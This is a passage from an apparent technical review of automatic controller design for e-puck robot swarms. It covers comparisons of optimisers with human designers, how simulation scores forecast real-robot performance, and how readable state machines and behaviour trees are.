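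7. Remove some robots during a run, add others, use weak batteries, and test in the worst wind or light that the mission allows.
8. If the robot, its sensors or the size of the swarm changes, run the design method again and go back to the first step.

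## Comparing human designers with automatic methods

Hand-written controllers can also do worse on real robots than in simulation. *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) reports this from the first controlled comparison of human designers and automatic methods for swarms. Francesca and colleagues republished the comparison in 2015 as Study A, with a follow-up, Study B. The two studies included 350 runs with 20 real e-pucks, and IRIDIA's later comparisons largely follow their protocol.

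### How Studies A and B worked

Five doctoral students took part, each with about two years of experience in swarm robotics. Each began by defining a mission for 20 robots, without knowing which design methods the study would compare. They had heard that Vanilla assembles ready-made modules but did not know which modules.

Each student then designed controllers for two missions that other students had defined. On the first day, they wrote a controller in C++ in any way they liked, a method Francesca and colleagues call U-Human, for unconstrained. On the second day, they used C-Human, for constrained, which required them to build a controller from Vanilla's twelve modules as a state machine with at most four states. In effect, they did by hand what Vanilla's optimiser does.

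The designers had four hours per controller, starting when they first read the mission. For U-Human, they started from an empty program that compiled and ran, and could search the internet and reuse their own old code. With both methods, they could watch the swarm in the ARGoS simulator and see its score, but they could not test anything on a robot.

Vanilla and EvoStick each had 200,000 simulations per mission. In four hours, a person watching two-minute runs at normal speed would see 120. The students could speed up the display, and they probably learned more from each run because they could see why a swarm failed, while the optimisers received only a score.

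In Study A, the team ran one controller per method and mission ten times on the robots, for a total of 200 runs. They ran the methods in random order so that weak batteries would not always affect the same method. Study B compared Chocolate, Vanilla and C-Human in another 150 runs. Chocolate designed new controllers for the same five missions, while the Vanilla and C-Human controllers came from Study A.

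### Rankings and exceptions

In the overall ranking across all five missions on the real robots, C-Human came first and Vanilla second in Study A, and both did significantly better than EvoStick and U-Human. In Study B's ranking, Chocolate did significantly better than C-Human, which again beat Vanilla.

Francesca and colleagues conclude that, under these conditions, Chocolate outperforms human designers whether or not the designers have to use its modules. However, they never tested Chocolate against the free C++ controllers, so the claim about designers who don't have to use the modules rests on C-Human having beaten those controllers in Study A.

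The ranking hides large differences between missions:

| Mission | Study A, real robots | Study B, real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter: gather in a shelter open on one side | C-Human and Vanilla ahead of U-Human and EvoStick | Chocolate best, then C-Human, then Vanilla |
| Network: cover a large area while staying connected | C-Human and EvoStick ahead, then Vanilla, then U-Human | Chocolate and C-Human level, Vanilla worse |
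| Coverage with forbidden areas | all four within a few centimetres | all three within 2 cm |
| Surface and perimeter: cover a white square and the edge of a black circle | EvoStick far behind, the other three level | Chocolate has the best median, but is clearly better only than Vanilla |
| Aggregation: gather on a black patch, with a light and a white patch as cues | Vanilla slightly ahead of both human methods, EvoStick well behind | Chocolate and Vanilla both ahead of C-Human |

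EvoStick performed worst on the mission with the square and the circle. Four of its ten runs counted as major failures because they ended with no robot on the square or no robot on the edge of the circle.

The network mission is the exception in EvoStick's favour. Two robots counted as connected if they were less than 25 cm apart, and the score was the area that the largest connected group covered at the end. If a chain of 20 robots breaks in the middle because two of them drift from 24 to 26 cm apart, the swarm loses about half its score. Success therefore depends on the range-and-bearing board, which measures distances poorly. Francesca and colleagues do not explain why EvoStick did well, although poor measurements might be expected to hurt a neural network especially. The students did well with the same modules that Vanilla used, so those modules did not rule out a good solution.

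Study B also happened to test whether such results are repeatable. In the shelter mission, Vanilla's controller transferred satisfactorily in Study A, but the same controller, with unchanged code, showed a significant mismatch between simulation and reality in Study B. Between the studies, the team had updated the robots' firmware and rebuilt the arena in a different place, and the robots, batteries and lamps had probably aged. A measurement of how much performance a controller loses on real robots may therefore hold only for a particular set of robots in a particular condition.

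### Why people did better with fewer options

The controllers that the students wrote in free C++ scored well in simulation but lost performance on the robots, most visibly in the network and aggregation missions. The controllers they built from modules usually lost less. This surprised the students, who had expected to do their best work in free C++. Francesca and colleagues explain the difference by the bias-variance tradeoff, as they do for neural networks. They argue that a designer with fewer options has fewer ways to fit the controller to the simulator.

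Practice could be another reason, since all the designers used free C++ on the first day and the modules on the second. By then they had spent four more hours with the simulator and the scoring script. But this practice should mainly have raised their scores in simulation, where the free controllers were already good, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Reversing the order for half of the designers would have settled the question.

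Besides restricting the students, the modules gave them parts that had already run on real e-pucks. A student who wrote obstacle avoidance from scratch could not check whether it worked on a real wall. Some of C-Human's advantage may therefore come from the modules being tested, rather than from there being few of them. Giving designers the modules as a software library and letting them add whatever else they wanted could separate the two effects, but neither study did this.

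The free code's performance loss matters more than the ranking to someone judging a controller. Francesca and colleagues conclude that experts find it difficult to predict whether a controller they developed in simulation will work in reality. An engineer's confidence in code that has never run on a robot is therefore weak evidence that it will work there, even if the engineer wrote every line.

### Habanero and ten human designers

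Salman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with more people and a different kind of mission. They tested Habanero, their method for e-pucks that coordinate through fading trails on the floor. Ten people took part, from bachelor's students to postdoctoral researchers. Seven had worked with real robots before, seven with ARGoS and six with the e-puck. The participants had to use Habanero's modules and were given four hours for each of four missions. Habanero and EvoPheromone, a neuroevolution method, had 100,000 simulations to design each controller.

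Salman and colleagues evaluated 160 controllers, ten for each method and mission, once in simulation and once with eight real robots, the only ones they had with the necessary equipment. Forty of the 160 were entries for a random walk, and people or optimisers designed the other 120.

In simulation, the human designers did about as well as Habanero on all four missions. On the real robots, Habanero was significantly better on three:

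- In aggregation, the robots could not detect one another and had to gather by following trails. The people's robots laid trails continuously, got trapped in patches of their own marks, and ended up in separate clusters. Habanero's robots marked only now and then, which left a few isolated spots to gather around.
- In decision making, a robot earned two points per time step in a blue region and one in a green region, and the coloured lights went out about halfway through. The people's swarms chose the blue region but could not stay there in the dark. Habanero's robots kept the place marked with trails.
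- In the rendezvous mission, the robots had to pass a narrow gate and be in a green region at the end. The people's robots mostly reached it, but often failed to stay after its light went out.

The fourth mission was a tie. The robots had to keep moving until a blue light appeared and then stand still. Both the people and Habanero produced robots that stopped at the light and used trails to alert the others. EvoPheromone's robots instead drifted towards the walls and came to rest there at about the time the light usually appeared. This earned good scores in some runs, even though the robots were not reacting to the light as the mission required.

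Across all four missions, Habanero ranked first, followed by the human designers, who did significantly better than EvoPheromone and the random walk.

The people's controllers matched Habanero's in simulation but performed worse on the robots, although both used the same modules. This complicates the explanation from Study A, because if a small set of modules were enough to protect a controller from the reality gap, both should have transferred equally well. Restricting controllers to a small set of modules may still help, since nobody in this study wrote free code for comparison. Salman and colleagues found that people relied more on random exploration and the colours of the walls, while Habanero relied more on the trails, but they say their experiment cannot establish which of these choices caused the difference.

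### Signals that people missed and signals that optimisers missed

Two simulation studies with opposite results suggest when each side has the advantage.

In *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots*, five shepherd robots had to gather ten sheep robots, scatter them, or drive them to marked areas. The sheep stood still unless something stimulated them. Depending on the version, they approached shepherds that displayed magenta, fled from shepherds that displayed cyan, or did both. Three versions of the sheep and three missions made nine scenarios. Neither the optimisers nor the human designers had advance information about how the sheep would react, so both had to rely on simulation.

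Three people with more than a year of experience in swarm robotics designed one controller for each scenario, using Pistacchio's modules. Two automatic methods, Pistacchio and the neuroevolution method EvoCMY, each designed ten controllers per scenario, with 100,000 simulations for each controller. Both methods did significantly better than the people, who did better than a random walk. The people mostly had their robots move the sheep by driving up to them, which works only within 3 cm. They rarely discovered that the sheep responded to colours from up to 40 cm away.

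The study found no difference between Pistacchio and EvoCMY, but the gap between modular controllers and neural networks usually appears only on real robots, which the study did not use. The handicap it gave the human designers is also somewhat artificial, because an engineer who has to move unfamiliar robots would normally ask how they react or test them one stimulus at a time.

Kuckling, van Pelt and Birattari (2022), in *AutoMoDe-Cedrata*, found the reverse. Cedrata assembles behaviour trees for e-pucks that can broadcast one of six signals, which have no meaning until a controller gives them one. Four people per mission, none of whom had used behaviour trees before, had up to four hours to design controllers from the same modules as Cedrata.

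In one mission, the robots had to gather in an area they could not detect, apart from a black spot in the middle. All the human designers had robots on the black spot call the others. Cedrata found this strategy in none of its ten designs with 50,000 simulations each, in one of ten with 100,000, and in four of ten with 200,000. Two other optimisers, genetic programming and grammatical evolution, never found it.

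In the other mission, the robots had to search for a white spot and all stop once one of them found it. The human designers again used signals and got the best scores, but none of the optimisers' controllers used signals. Their robots spread out, which usually brought one of them over the spot, and then slowed down. The score counted a robot as stationary if it moved no more than 5 mm in a tenth of a second, so a robot moving at 4 cm per second counted as having stopped.

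Kuckling and colleagues suggest that the optimisers missed the signals because communication needs one robot to send a signal and another to react to it. An optimiser that finds only one of these behaviours does not improve the score, whereas a person thinks of both together. In the shepherding missions, by contrast, the sheep were already programmed to react, so a shepherd that happened to display the right colour raised the score immediately.

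If this explanation is right, optimisers do better when a good strategy can be built in steps that each raise the score, and people do better when several parts must be in place before the score improves. Two studies are too few to confirm this, and people do not always find a use for signals. In a third mission, which Kuckling, van Pelt and Birattari (2021) describe in an online supplement, robots had to forage without light sensors, and neither the people nor the optimisers found a way of using signals that beat simple exploration.

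The supplement also contains evidence that the optimisers were partly at fault. Maple, whose robots cannot send signals, did better than Cedrata in the stopping mission by having robots halt once they had enough neighbours. Cedrata had every module needed for that strategy but did not find it.

### Language models and people who use them

The newest comparisons replace the human designer with a language model. *Training LLMs to translate Mission Descriptions in Natural Language into Controller*, from the University of Konstanz, compares Maple with a seven-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned for the task. The four types of mission were aggregation, foraging, distribution and connection. The model matched Maple's controllers in individual cases and produced usable controllers for types of mission it had not met in training. On average, its controllers performed worse than Maple's, and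 their quality varied widely. Seven billion parameters is small for a language model, so this result is a poor guide to what the leading models can do.

GenSwarm scored lower on average than the expert controllers, but this result is also hard to interpret because some of the expert controllers Ji and colleagues used were established algorithms. The comparison does not show how well an expert could write a controller for a new mission in a few hours.

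In Kraus and Kuckling's foraging mission, the people who outscored reinforcement learning were steering the swarm live. They were not designing a controller, because they could see the whole arena and intervene at any moment.

None of these studies compared an optimiser with human designers who used a language model, under equal conditions. This comparison would now be the most useful, because many engineers would use a language model to write the C++ code that the students of 2014 wrote by themselves. It would remove much of the typing and debugging from the four hours. It might not help with transfer to real robots, since a language model given only simulation results would also lack information about what happens on the real floor.

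### How far the results reach

In studies A and B, each method contributed only one controller per mission, so C-Human's result comes from five controllers by five people. Running each controller ten times measures its performance well but does not show what another designer would produce, or what Chocolate would produce if it ran again.

A numerical example shows how much this matters. Suppose that scores vary between controllers with a standard deviation of 4 points, and between runs of the same controller with one of 5. If a team spends ten runs on a single controller, its estimate of the method's average has a standard error of

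$$\sqrt{4^2+\frac{5^2}{10}}\approx 4.3 \text{ points.}$$

If it runs ten different controllers once each, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2+5^2}{10}}\approx 2.0 \text{ points,}$$

for the same number of robot runs. Salman and colleagues used the better arrangement, which is a good reason to give their result more weight than its eight robots might suggest. The shepherding study used it for the optimisers but had only one human design per scenario.

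Five missions is also a small sample. If two methods were equally good, one of them would still win all five by chance one time in 16. Chocolate's result against C-Human was weaker than that, as it was clearly ahead in two missions, slightly ahead in one and about level in two.

The automatic methods also had a second attempt. After Vanilla lost to C-Human, the researchers replaced its optimiser and tested the result, Chocolate, on the same five missions against the controllers the students had already made. The students did not get another four hours. The advantage was probably small, because the researchers changed only the optimiser and used its default settings, and Chocolate has since done well on other missions. Still, new missions would have made the comparison fairer.

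One design session in Study A took either four hours of a student's time or about 930 processor-hours on the cluster. These figures are difficult to compare, and neither includes the work of writing the modules and the simulator. A professional engineer might spend weeks on a controller instead of four hours. Optimisers also improve with more computation, so it is hard to guess whether human designers or optimisers would benefit more from extra time, and nobody has measured how the ranking changes.

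The ban on robot tests probably hurt the free designers most. Their controllers lost performance on real robots, and a person who sees a robot stuck against a wall can often fix the cause in minutes. The ban makes sense for comparing methods that must work without robot tests, but it makes the results a poor guide to projects in which engineers can test on a few robots.

The five designers also co-wrote both papers. Francesca and colleagues say they listed them as authors to give credit and establish accountability. This dual role is less of a concern because the designers had expected their free code to win, and it did not. A more likely problem is that all five came from one research group and had learned similar habits. Francesca and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not generalise to all swarm experts. The later studies did little to fix this. Kuckling and colleagues thank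 five participants, most of whom, including Garzón Ramos, Kegeleirs and Mendiburu, have published research on AutoMoDe.

Every comparison between human designers and AutoMoDe described here comes from IRIDIA, which developed the automatic methods, and uses some version of the e-puck robot. Anyone can check Study A using the scores, videos, formulas and original mission descriptions in its downloadable supplement, *An experiment in automatic design of robot swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014). But reanalyzing the same data cannot show what would happen with other robots.

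The evidence therefore suggests only that a good optimiser usually does at least as well as people who have a few hours, no robots and a fixed set of modules, except where the mission needs a signalling scheme that the optimiser fails to discover. Only Study A included people who wrote free code, and Vanilla, the method that beat them on average, is no longer the best. A supplier who tells a defence ministry that its software "outperforms human experts" should be able to say how long the experts had, what they were allowed to use, and whether they worked with the actual aircraft.

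### A protocol for a fairer comparison

A better study would keep the strengths of Studies A and B: missions from people who do not know the methods, the same simulator and sensors for everyone, and randomly ordered runs on real robots. It would differ in the following ways.

1. Fix the design methods first, then collect 15 or more missions from several laboratories and from likely users. If a method changes after its results are in, it gets new missions.
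2. Recruit at least ten designers from different groups and companies, and none from among the authors. Let half of them start with free code and half with the modules.
3. Include people who may use the modules as a library and add their own code, people who work with a language model, a language model alone, and people who may edit an optimiser's result.
4. Record the controllers at several points, for example after four hours, two days and two weeks of human work, and after 20,000, 200,000 and two million simulations. Report hours, computing time and money separately, including the cost of writing the modules.
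5. Run the whole comparison twice, once without robots and once with a fixed allowance of test runs on them. An automatic method can use its allowance to choose between finished candidates.
6. Collect several controllers per method and mission, and spread the robot runs over them instead of repeating one controller many times.
7. Keep the people who place and restart the robots from knowing which method designed a controller, and count every run.
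8. Score each run a second time with a formula that no designer or optimiser has seen, and count collisions and other violations separately. This would expose robots that creep instead of stopping.
9. Before the robot runs, ask every designer to write down the score they expect and the worst thing the swarm might do. For the automatic methods, use the simulated score as the forecast. None of the studies above tested whether people can predict their own swarms better than a simulator can.
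10. Have a second laboratory repeat part of the study with a different robot, preferably one that neither the modules' authors nor the designers have used before.

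## Forecasting real performance from simulation

In 2022, Ligot and Birattari tested how well scores in the design model forecast scores on real robots. They used data from seven earlier studies, including the 2021 comparison of neural networks and the human designers' controllers from Studies A and B. The data contain scores from 1,385 e-puck runs of 1,021 controllers, which 18 design methods had produced for 45 missions. All the methods had used the same design model, so the researchers could rerun each controller in that model, from the same starting positions as on the robots, and compare the scores. Their study is the most direct measurement so far of how predictable each kind of controller is.

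### Error, best and regret

Ligot and Birattari judged the forecasts by three measures. *Error* compares the forecast $\bar\theta$ for one controller with its real score $\theta$:

$$\text{error}=\left(\frac{\bar\theta-\theta}{\theta}\right)^2.$$

The square root of the error is the difference between the forecast and the real score, as a fraction of the real score. If the forecast is 30 items and the robots collect 20, the error is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5, so the forecast was off by half the real score.

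*Best* concerns two controllers, X and Y, from the same study. It is 1 if the controller with the higher forecast also did better on the robots, and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{best}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \arg\max(\bar\theta_X,\bar\theta_Y)=\arg\max(\theta_X,\theta_Y),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Regret* is the cost of a wrong choice, where $\theta_{\text{pick}}$ is the real score of the controller with the higher forecast:

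$$\text{regret}=\frac{\max(\theta_X,\theta_Y)-\theta_{\text{pick}}}{\max(\theta_X,\theta_Y)}.$$

Suppose X is forecast to collect 40 items but collects 15, and Y is forecast to collect 35 but collects 20. This is a rank inversion, so *best* is 0. Choosing X loses 5 of the 20 items that Y would have collected, a regret of 0.25.

### Forecasts from the design model

The median squared error, relative to the real score, was almost 26 for neuroevolution, 0.1 for modular methods and 0.08 for human designers. The typical forecast for an evolved network therefore missed by about five times the real score, so a swarm that collected 5 items in reality would have had a forecast of about 30. The typical miss was about 32% of the real score for modular controllers and about 28% for human-designed ones.

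The figure for human designs is weak evidence about hand-written code. The students in Studies A and B wrote only ten controllers, and Ligot and Birattari also counted the random walk as a human design, although it behaves almost identically in simulation and reality.

The design model was even less useful for choosing between controllers. Across 43,520 pairs, it picked the better one only 47% of the time, which is about as good as chance. The average regret was 0.26. Since a correct choice has no regret, a wrong one must have lost about half of the better controller's score on average (0.26 divided by 0.53).

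Some of these rank inversions are probably luck. Most controllers ran only once on the robots, so chance determines which of two equally good controllers scores higher. Ties may also matter. They are common in missions scored by how many of 20 robots reach a patch, and the formula for best doesn't specify how to treat them.

### Poor performance or poor predictability?

The figure of 26 exaggerates how much harder neural networks are to predict, because the formula divides by the real score. Suppose one controller drops from 10 items in simulation to 2 on the robots, and another from 48 to 40. Both forecasts are 8 items too high, but the formula gives errors of 16 and 0.04. A low real score increases the error, so these figures mix low performance with low predictability.

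An error of 26 means that the real score was 84% below the forecast. An error of 0.1 means that it was 24% below, if the forecast was too high. These losses are close to the 81% and 29% lost by EvoStick and Chocolate in the same paper's redesign experiment. The networks therefore lost about 3.5 times as large a share of their simulated score as the modular controllers, although their median error was 260 times as large.

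Even a large loss is easy to forecast unless it varies from one controller to the next, and the median error does not measure that variation.

The error also penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. If scores are positive, a forecast that is too low has an error of at most 1, but one that is too high can have an error of any size. Predicting a score of zero for every controller would give an error of exactly 1 each time, and the design model's median error across all 1,021 controllers was also 1.0.

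A mission's scoring system also affects the forecast error. A swarm that fails at foraging scores close to zero, which can make the error enormous. In a mission called decision, 20 robots have to gather in the correct half of the arena. The score starts at 24,000 and falls by one point for each robot in the wrong half at each time step. A swarm that simply spreads out evenly still scores about 12,000, so even a forecast of the full 24,000 has an error of only 1.

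### Building and sampling pseudo-realities

A pseudo-reality is a second simulation that a controller was not designed in, used on the reasoning that a controller that performs well there is more likely to perform well in the real world. In *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, Ligot and Birattari (2018) used a pseudo-reality to reproduce both rank inversions and performance losses without any robots.

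They found their first pseudo-reality by trial and error. Francesca and colleagues had reported that EvoStick beat Vanilla in simulation but lost to it on real robots, both in foraging and in gathering on one of two patches. Ligot and Birattari changed the simulator's noise settings until they saw similar effects in simulation alone, and stopped at the first settings that worked. Later, they drew pseudo-realities at random from a range of settings:

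| Noise setting | Design model | Hand-tuned pseudo-reality | Range for random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels (standard deviation) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Proximity sensors (largest error) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Light sensors (largest error) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 to 1.50 |
| Ground sensors (largest error) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Range-and-bearing board (chance of failing to locate a neighbour) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.00 |

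To make a forecast from random draws, an engineer draws a value for each of the five settings, runs the controller once in the resulting simulation, and does this $k$ times with new values each time. The forecast is the median of the $k$ scores, so a few extreme simulations have little effect on it.

Ligot and Birattari tried values of $k$ from 1 to 500. The median error fell from 0.41 with one simulation to 0.295 with 50, but they detected no significant differences among values of 10 or more. The share of correct choices stopped improving at 53.4%, with 30 simulations, and was slightly lower with 500. Thirty to 50 simulations are therefore enough. At the speed of the cluster that Francesca and colleagues used, 50 two-minute runs would take one processor core about 14 minutes.

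More simulations average out chance differences between them, but they cannot correct an error that all of them share with the design model, such as walls that are too slippery. This is probably why adding simulations stops improving the forecast.

The researchers also checked whether pseudo-realities that differed more from the design model gave better forecasts. The correlations were practically zero, between −0.02 and 0.03, so they don't help in choosing how much noise to add. Making the simulator as realistic as possible instead would be difficult for swarms because, according to *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics*, detailed simulations of up to thousands of robots would need more computing power than anyone could reasonably provide in 2023.

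### What pseudo-reality improved

| | Design model | Hand-tuned pseudo-reality | One random pseudo-reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error, all controllers | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Median error, neuroevolution | almost 26 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Median error, modular methods | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Median error, human designers | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Correct choices, all pairs | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Correct choices, same kind of method | 45% | 46% | 45% |
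| Correct choices, different kinds of method | 51% | 67% | 60% |
| Average regret, all pairs | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Ligot and Birattari hand-tuned the pseudo-reality for two methods and two missions, but it also worked on many more of each. This is good evidence that the improvement was not a fluke, at least for e-pucks.

But nearly all the improvement in error came from neural networks, whose median error fell from almost 26 to 1. Predicting zero for every network would also have given a median error of 1. If scores are positive, dividing every network's simulated score by six would have brought the median error on these data to 1 or less. The number six comes from the same data, so this correction would need a test on new missions, but pseudo-reality should beat such a simple rule before anyone concludes that it predicts the performance of individual networks well.

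Choices improved only when the two controllers came from different kinds of method. Much of this gain may arise because networks lose more performance than modular controllers, and an engineer who knows this can apply it without a second simulation. When both controllers came from the same kind of method, even the hand-tuned pseudo-reality was right only 46% of the time, so it would not have helped a user choose among ten networks from EvoStick.

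Fairly accurate forecasts therefore did not lead to correct rankings. An error of 32% is small compared with the errors for neural networks, but large compared with the differences between similar controllers. If two swarms would really collect 20 and 22 items, and each forecast is typically off by 6 or 7, the forecasts will often put them in the wrong order. The figures for pairs of the same kind combine neuroevolution, modular methods and human designers, so they do not show whether modular controllers were easier to rank than neural networks.

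### Other tests of simulated forecasts

In 2020, *Modular automatic design of collective behaviors for robots* had already compared scores in pseudo-reality with those of 20 real e-pucks on three missions. The researchers tested Chocolate, a variant called Gianduja that lets robots broadcast one bit, and a neural network method that also lets them do so. Each method designed 14 controllers per mission. Pseudo-reality correctly predicted that Gianduja would perform best overall, but it overestimated Gianduja's score in the gathering mission. In a mission where the robots had to stop on a signal, it did not predict how widely the real scores would vary.

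The researchers then used pseudo-reality instead of robots to test 252 controllers for swarms that exchange two or three bits. This saved a great deal of work. However, they suspected that real robots had trouble locating the neighbours that were sending messages, and most of the new controllers came from extensions of Gianduja that rely on the same ability. Pseudo-reality may well have overestimated their performance also. Kegeleirs and Birattari wrote in 2025 that pseudo-reality might be a partial remedy but cannot guarantee reliability in the real world.

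In research on robot arms, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced mean maximum rank violation, a measure related to regret. For each controller, it takes the largest gap in real performance between that controller and any other controller that simulation misranked relative to it, and then averages these gaps. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains that swapping the ranks of two nearly equal controllers matters less than swapping those of two very different ones.

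In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a video-generating simulator ranked eight versions of a controller correctly but underestimated their success rates. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.60 for five controllers in a different simulator, meaning that it ordered 8 of the 10 pairs correctly. The mean maximum rank violation was only 0.064, so the misordered controllers had similar real success rates. These rankings are much more accurate than those for swarms, but they are based on success rates over many attempts, whereas Ligot and Birattari mostly compared single runs.

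### A forecasting procedure

Suppose a team has a foraging controller from Chocolate that collects an average of 30 items in the design model, and can do ten runs with real robots. The team can base a first forecast on the design method's record. Chocolate's controllers lost about 29% of their performance in the redesign experiment, which suggests the real robots will collect about 21 items. If the method or the robot is new, no such record exists and the team should plan more real runs.

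Next, the team should run the controller in about 50 pseudo-realities that vary in noise, friction, collisions and differences between robots. If the median is 24 items but five runs end below 10, the team should watch those five to find out what went wrong. If it used these simulations to choose among several candidates, it needs a new set of pseudo-realities for the forecast. It should then write down the expected average and the worst plausible result before testing the real robots.

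The real runs can then correct the forecast. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines a few real runs with many simulated ones. The team runs the robots from $n$ random starting arrangements and simulates the same arrangements. It also simulates $N$ others. If $Y_i$ is a real score and $f$ a simulated one, the estimate of the real average is

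$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i-f(X_i)\bigr).$$

For example, suppose 500 extra simulations average 30 items. In the ten paired runs, the robots average 19 and the simulator 29, so the correction is −10 and the estimate is 20. If the standard deviation is 4 for the ten differences and 6 for the simulated scores, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 to 23. The ten real scores alone, also with a standard deviation of 6, would give an interval from about 15 to 23.

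The method helps only if starting arrangements that suit the simulated swarm also tend to suit the real one. In a swarm, one early collision can change the rest of the run, so the simulated and real scores may be almost unrelated. The differences would then have a standard deviation of about 8.5, and the corrected interval would be wider than the one from the real runs alone. In that case, the team should report only the average of the real runs. With only ten runs, these intervals assume that scores roughly follow a bell curve. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes intervals that avoid this assumption but need a score with a known minimum and maximum.

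These intervals are for the average score, but a user may care more about the next run. If conditions stay the same, the next run has at most a 1 in 11 chance of scoring below the worst of ten earlier runs. Lowering that limit to 1 in 20 takes 19 earlier runs. A team that needs only a lower limit on the chance of success could instead try a deliberately harsh simulator, as Vega and colleagues did, but would still have to check on real robots that the simulator is harsh enough.

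Somebody should also watch the real runs, because a corrected score can fail to reflect a change in behaviour. When Kraus and Kuckling tested their controllers on real robots, one that should have dispersed the robots came closer to gathering them.

A team choosing between two controllers of the same kind should test both on the robots, unless the difference between their forecasts is far larger than the usual forecast error. The team should also record every forecast with the real result, including the failures, so that it can base its next forecast on its own record with those robots.

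## Reading a controller before it is used

An engineer can forecast a controller's score from simulation without looking at the program. Supporters of state machines and behaviour trees claim that these controllers have the further advantage that a person can read them and find faults before any robot moves. The two-state machine that Francesca and colleagues published in 2015 is small enough to test how much a person can learn from reading a controller.

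### One robot on a black patch

In the machine described earlier, a robot drives towards its neighbours and stops on black floor. Once stopped, it starts driving again immediately if the floor is grey. Otherwise, it restarts with a probability of 0.25 at each update, so on the black patch it drives for about one update in five.

These short drives are enough to carry a lone robot off the patch. At 16 cm per second, the e-puck's top speed in the 2015 experiments, the robot moves 1.6 cm in each update it spends driving, and it drives for one update every half second on average. With no neighbours in range it drives straight ahead, so it crosses a patch 60 cm wide in about 19 seconds. Changing only the probability in the diagram, from 0.25 to 0.01, would lengthen the crossing to more than six minutes, three times the length of a run.

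The grey-floor rule has little effect, though it looks important on the diagram. A robot enters the stop state only on black floor and doesn't drive in that state, so the rule applies mainly to robots that overshoot the edge or get pushed off. Without the rule, these robots would leave the stop state 0.3 seconds later on average.

A careful reader can work all this out for one robot, but for 20 robots the diagram leaves out most of what matters: the starting positions, the size of the patch, and how far the robots can detect one another. Attraction pulls a robot towards its neighbours, not towards the patch, so a cluster that forms on the grey floor can draw robots off the black. Stopped robots don't move aside, so a few near the edge may block the rest. A reader can list these possibilities but cannot tell from the diagram how many robots will be on the patch after two minutes, or how quickly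 they will get there. Francesca and colleagues printed the machine to illustrate a notation and gave no score for it. The students who designed such machines for their study could see the diagrams on screen but still worked by trial and error in the simulator.

*A model-based framework for learning transparent swarm behaviors* (2021) gives a reason why reading a controller is not enough to predict a swarm's behavior. A controller specifies what a robot does in each situation it detects, but contains no model of which situation comes next. In a swarm, the next situation depends largely on the other robots.

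### Behaviour trees

Behaviour trees come from video games, where they control non-player characters. At every update, a signal called a tick starts at the root of the tree and travels down the branches. Each branch ends in a condition, such as "is the floor black?", or an action, such as "turn left". These return success or failure, or running if an action needs more time. The two main kinds of inner node are sequences and selectors. A sequence ticks its children from left to right as long as they succeed, which suits "do this, then that". A selector does so as long as they fail, which suits "try this, otherwise that". Some versions remember which child was running and resume there at the next tick.

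A memoryless selector in a behaviour tree might have three branches: if an obstacle is close, turn away; if the floor is black, stop; otherwise, drive towards neighbours. The robot checks the branches from the left at every update, so avoiding obstacles always comes first. A state machine with the same three behaviours needs an arrow for every possible switch, up to six. Adding a rule for a low battery takes one new branch on the left of the tree, but a new arrow from each existing state in the state machine. Every branch is also a complete tree, so a reader can study it separately. The order of the branches still matters, because if the designer swaps the first two, a robot on the black floor no longer turns away from obstacles.

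Ligot and colleagues built Maple to test whether behaviour trees help automatic design. It uses the same modules and optimiser as Chocolate. The conditions can return success or failure, but the behaviours have no natural end, so they can only return "running". Maple therefore uses a restricted tree with up to four pairs of a behaviour and a condition. The robot executes the first behaviour until the paired condition is true, then moves to the next pair, and returns to the first pair after the last.

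Such a tree is fairly easy to read, but translating the two-state machine into one would change the robot's behaviour. In the translation, the robot drives towards neighbours until the floor is black, then stops until a random draw with a probability of 0.25 succeeds. The grey-floor exit is dropped because Maple allows only one exit per behaviour. With this tree, a robot on the patch would never move. The state machine acts before it checks its conditions, so every return to attraction produces one update of driving. Maple's tree checks the condition first and skips the driving on black floor. Neither diagram shows this order of execution, which determines whether a lone robot leaves after 19 seconds or stays for good.

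### Maple's three studies

The first study tested how well controllers transfer from simulation to robots. Maple, Chocolate and EvoStick each designed ten controllers for foraging and ten for gathering on one of two black patches, with 50,000 simulations per design. Maple and Chocolate performed about equally well both in simulation and on 20 e-pucks, and their performance dropped less than EvoStick's on the robots. Ligot and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the ready-made modules, and that it matters less whether a tree or a state machine connects them.

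The second study varied the number of simulations available to the design process. Maple has far fewer possible controllers to search, and with 5,000 simulations it outperformed Chocolate on both missions. With 200,000, Chocolate did better at foraging and the two performed equally well at gathering. Maple allows only one exit per behaviour, so it apparently cannot express Chocolate's strategy of leaving the nest immediately.

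The third study tried five other tree structures in simulation. Only one beat Maple at gathering, and it did worse than Maple at foraging. With four of the five structures, most gathering trees did not include the stop behaviour. The robots stood still whenever no action was running, and the optimised trees relied on this to stop them. A reviewer who searched such a tree for "stop" would wrongly conclude that the robots never stop.

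Ligot and colleagues found that behavior trees outperformed state machines only when the simulation budget was small. They did not compare how well people understood the two kinds of controller, although *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) mentions transparency to a human observer as a reason for using trees in swarms.

### Evolved trees and how people simplified them

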